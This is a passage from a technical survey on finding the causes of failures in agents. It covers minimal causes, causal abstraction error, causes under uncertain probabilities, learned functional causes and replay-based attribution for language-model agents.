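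However, minimal causes may not exist when there are infinitely many variables. In another example, a room with its heater off cools by 0.1 degrees per unit of time, from 20 degrees to 18 after 20 units. With the heater on, it would warm by 0.5 degrees per unit. Turning the heater on for any stretch of that time would have left the room warmer than 18 degrees, so the heater's being off during that stretch satisfies AC1 and AC2. But so does its being off during half of any such stretch, so no stretch is minimal and none satisfies AC3.

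Peters and Halpern handle this example by letting a single instant be the cause. This works because a heater turned on for an instant may stay on for a while, and AC2 requires only that the outcome could have been different. They see no reason why the same approach should work for other systems, and they leave the general problem open. One option they mention is to accept as a cause the fact that the heater was off during *some* stretch of time.

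They also write that the problem disappears if we ask why the room was no warmer than 19 degrees, but this seems mistaken. The heater would have had to run for more than 1⅔ units, and any stretch longer than that contains a shorter one that is still long enough.

For most learned agents, this problem does not arise when a safety property fails. The policy acts in discrete steps and the violation happens at a particular step, so only finitely many decisions came before it. The problem does arise with requirements about unbounded runs. If a robot must return to its charger infinitely often but never does, it would have to change infinitely many decisions to meet the requirement. Any infinite set of visits would be enough, and would still be enough with one visit removed, so there is no minimal cause. Baier and colleagues' Shapley values divide responsibility among finitely many states instead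 of infinitely many decisions, so for this kind of requirement a finite model avoids the problem as well as making the calculation easier.

### When grouping states changes the cause

Engineers often make a large or continuous system finite by treating similar states as one. Abstraction-refinement does this, as does Lu and colleagues' division of a controller into cells. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) defines when such a simplification is exact. Suppose we calculate an intervention's effect in the detailed model and then translate the result into the coarse description. The coarse model is an exact abstraction if we always get the same result by translating the intervention first and calculating its effect in the coarse model.

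Beckers and Halpern warn against replacing several variables with their sum if settings with the same sum can have different outcomes. The same applies to merging the values of one variable. *Comparing Causal Frameworks* (2023) gives the example of treating doses of 300 to 600 milligrams of aspirin as "took aspirin". This is valid as long as all these doses would have had the same outcome for a given person.

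Merging two states can change the cause. For example, a car travels 20 metres per step towards a wall and needs 9 metres to stop. It has two chances to brake and uses neither. If it starts 32 metres away, it is 12 metres from the wall at its second chance, and braking there would still prevent the crash. If it starts 28 metres away, it is only 8 metres away at its second chance, too close to stop. The second failure to brake is therefore a but-for cause of the crash in the first case but not in the second.

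A coarse model might merge both distances into one state, "close". If braking prevents a crash from that state in the model, the test wrongly counts the second decision as a cause of the crash from 8 metres. If braking fails from that state, the test wrongly rules out the second decision as a cause of the crash from 12 metres.

Exact abstractions are rare in science, so *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) measures how far a coarse model is from exact. Its basic measure is the largest difference between the results of the two routes, over all allowed interventions and contexts. If a crash counts as 1 and safety as 0, the merged braking model has an error of 1, the largest possible.

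Another version averages the error over contexts. Suppose only 1% of cars reach the 8-metre mark and the coarse model assumes that braking works. Its average error is then 0.01, which is low enough to predict how many crashes braking would prevent, but its verdict is wrong for a car that was 8 metres away.

Grouping can also magnify errors in the detailed model. Beckers and colleagues prove that the combined error is at most the original error multiplied by the largest factor by which grouping can magnify a difference. For crashes this factor can be large. If a simulator places a car 0.02 metres from its true position, it may turn a near miss into a collision. When collisions are coded as 0 or 1, the error then grows from 0.02 to 1.

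Even an exact abstraction can change the degree of responsibility. The model that replaced the three braking decisions with their total, N, is exact for interventions that set all three, but it raised the degree from 1/2 to 1. The model with N has no intervention that corresponds to changing one decision. Beckers and Halpern describe the same limitation in an election model that combines 99 voters into three groups. Their model can predict the effect of an advertisement, but it is unclear what changing one person's vote would mean there.

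### When the probabilities are uncertain

Even when the list of states is finite, the transition probabilities usually come from limited data. *Probability-Raising Causality for Uncertain Parametric Markov Decision Processes with PAC Guarantees* (Oura and Ito, 2025) adapts the search for probability-raising causes to this situation. It assumes that the unknown probabilities follow some distribution that a program can sample from.

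In the delivery robot example, if x is the crash probability on ice, the overall crash probability is 0.2x + 0.08. The icy state therefore raises the probability of a crash when x > 0.1. Suppose the designers know only that x is between 0.05 and 0.35, with all values equally likely. The probability that ice is a cause is then 5/6. Using only the average value of x, 0.2, would classify ice as a cause and hide the 1/6 probability that it is not.

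Oura and Ito's method works as follows:

1. The program draws N sets of transition probabilities, each of which gives an ordinary MDP.
2. In each MDP, it applies Baier and colleagues' test to every state to find the strict causes.
3. For each candidate set of states, it counts the MDPs in which the set is a cause. From this count it calculates a lower bound on the probability that the set is a cause.
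4. It selects sets that between them cover as many failures as possible in every sampled MDP, and it drops redundant ones.

The bound holds with a chosen confidence β. If a set is a cause in all N samples, the bound is (1 − β)^(1/N). At 99% confidence, this is 0.995 with 1,000 samples and 0.955 with 100.

The method was tested on a robot in a 10-by-10 grid with two danger spots. The probability of failure was between 0.45 and 0.6 at the first spot and between 0.5 and 0.7 at the second. Which cells were causes depended on which spot was more dangerous. With 100 samples and a very low threshold of 0.001, the method found the causes for both cases. A simpler method that used the average probabilities found only the causes for the more common case, where the second spot is more dangerous, and missed those for the other case, which has a probability of 1/6 if the two values are independent.

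When Oura and Ito raised the threshold to 0.1, their method also reported only the causes for the more common case. A probability of 1/6 is above 0.1, but 100 samples are too few to show this with 99% confidence. If a set is a cause in 17 of them, the lower bound on its probability is only about 0.06. An engineer who wants to find less likely causes therefore needs a low threshold or many more samples.

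The guarantee also depends on the assumed distribution. If the true crash probability on ice is outside the range the designers considered, more samples will not reveal the mistake.

### When a program learns the model from data

*Automated Discovery of Functional Actual Causes in Complex Environments* (Chuck, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that learns from recorded states what influenced an outcome, without a known causal model. The method is also meant to exclude causes that are technically correct but useless. In the paper's example, a robot pushes a block across a table while an obstacle stands far behind it. The obstacle could have stood in front of the block and stopped it, so under the Halpern-Pearl definition its position is a cause of the block's movement. By the same reasoning, every object in a crowded room would be a cause.

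To avoid this, they divide the possible states into regions. Within each region, the outcome depends only on certain variables, and only these can be causes. They choose the division with the lowest total score, where each region's score is its number of states multiplied by the number of variables that matter there.

In their smallest example, a robot has four possible positions and an obstacle has three, which makes 12 states. The robot moves one place to the right unless the obstacle is there. The obstacle is a cause only in the two states where it blocks the robot, so both positions matter in those states and only the robot's position matters in the other ten. The total score counts the variables that matter in each state, which gives 2 × 2 + 10 × 1 = 14, compared with 24 if both variables mattered in every state.

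Trying every division is impossible for continuous states, so Chuck and colleagues train two neural networks. One chooses which variables to keep in each state, and the other predicts the outcome from those variables alone. Training penalises both prediction errors and the number of variables kept. The table shows how often this method and three existing ones misidentified causes.

| Task | Chuck and colleagues | Gradients | Attention | Random replacement values |
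|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven artificial systems | 0.2–9.3% | 2.1–46% | 9.9–50% | 7.7–47% |
| Robot pushing a block | 13% | 22% | 39% | 41% |
| Simplified Breakout (a ball-and-paddle game) | 3.6% | 10% | 16% | 35% |

The comparison gives the older methods an advantage, since each used the threshold that gave it the best result. But in the robot and Breakout tasks, the correct answers came from the simulator's record of which objects interacted, so the figures measure how well the method detects interactions rather than how well it finds Halpern-Pearl causes. Chuck and colleagues add that without careful tuning, training can end with either none or all of the variables counted as causes.

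These tests explain only the next position of a block or ball, but the decision that caused a crash may have come many steps earlier. An investigator would have to link many results, each of which could be wrong. The recorded runs must also include alternatives to the agent's actions, or the network's predictions of their effects will be guesses.

### Replaying agents built on language models

Nobody has a transition model for agents built on large language models, which choose their steps by generating text. Developers can sometimes restore a failed run at a chosen step, change something and let the agent continue. *DoVer* (2025) tests suspected causes this way. *CausalFlow* (2026) counts a step as causal if at least one corrected version of it turns failure into success. When no program can execute the later steps, it predicts them instead. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) has the model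 choose a step again many times and measures how often the run still fails. This makes harmless early steps look like causes, because the agent also makes all its later choices again, including the one that caused the failure. Shah therefore blames the latest step at which choosing again still has a clear effect. So far, the evidence for this rule comes from small artificial models with known causes. *Who&When Pro* provides a larger set of known causes in 12,326 failed runs, each made by replaying the start of a successful run exactly and then inserting one error.

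All of these tests depend on accurate replay. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) found in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that replay can be less accurate than it appears. They saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, using a fixed program in place of a language model. The restored runs differed from the original in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time. The restored copies agreed with one another, so comparing only the copies would have missed the problem. The saved states lacked the current position in the sequence of random numbers, and once they restored this too, all 24 runs matched. The differences never changed the final result of the task, but their effect on a language model's decisions remains unmeasured. For the replay methods they reviewed,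 Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no report of how closely restored runs match the originals.
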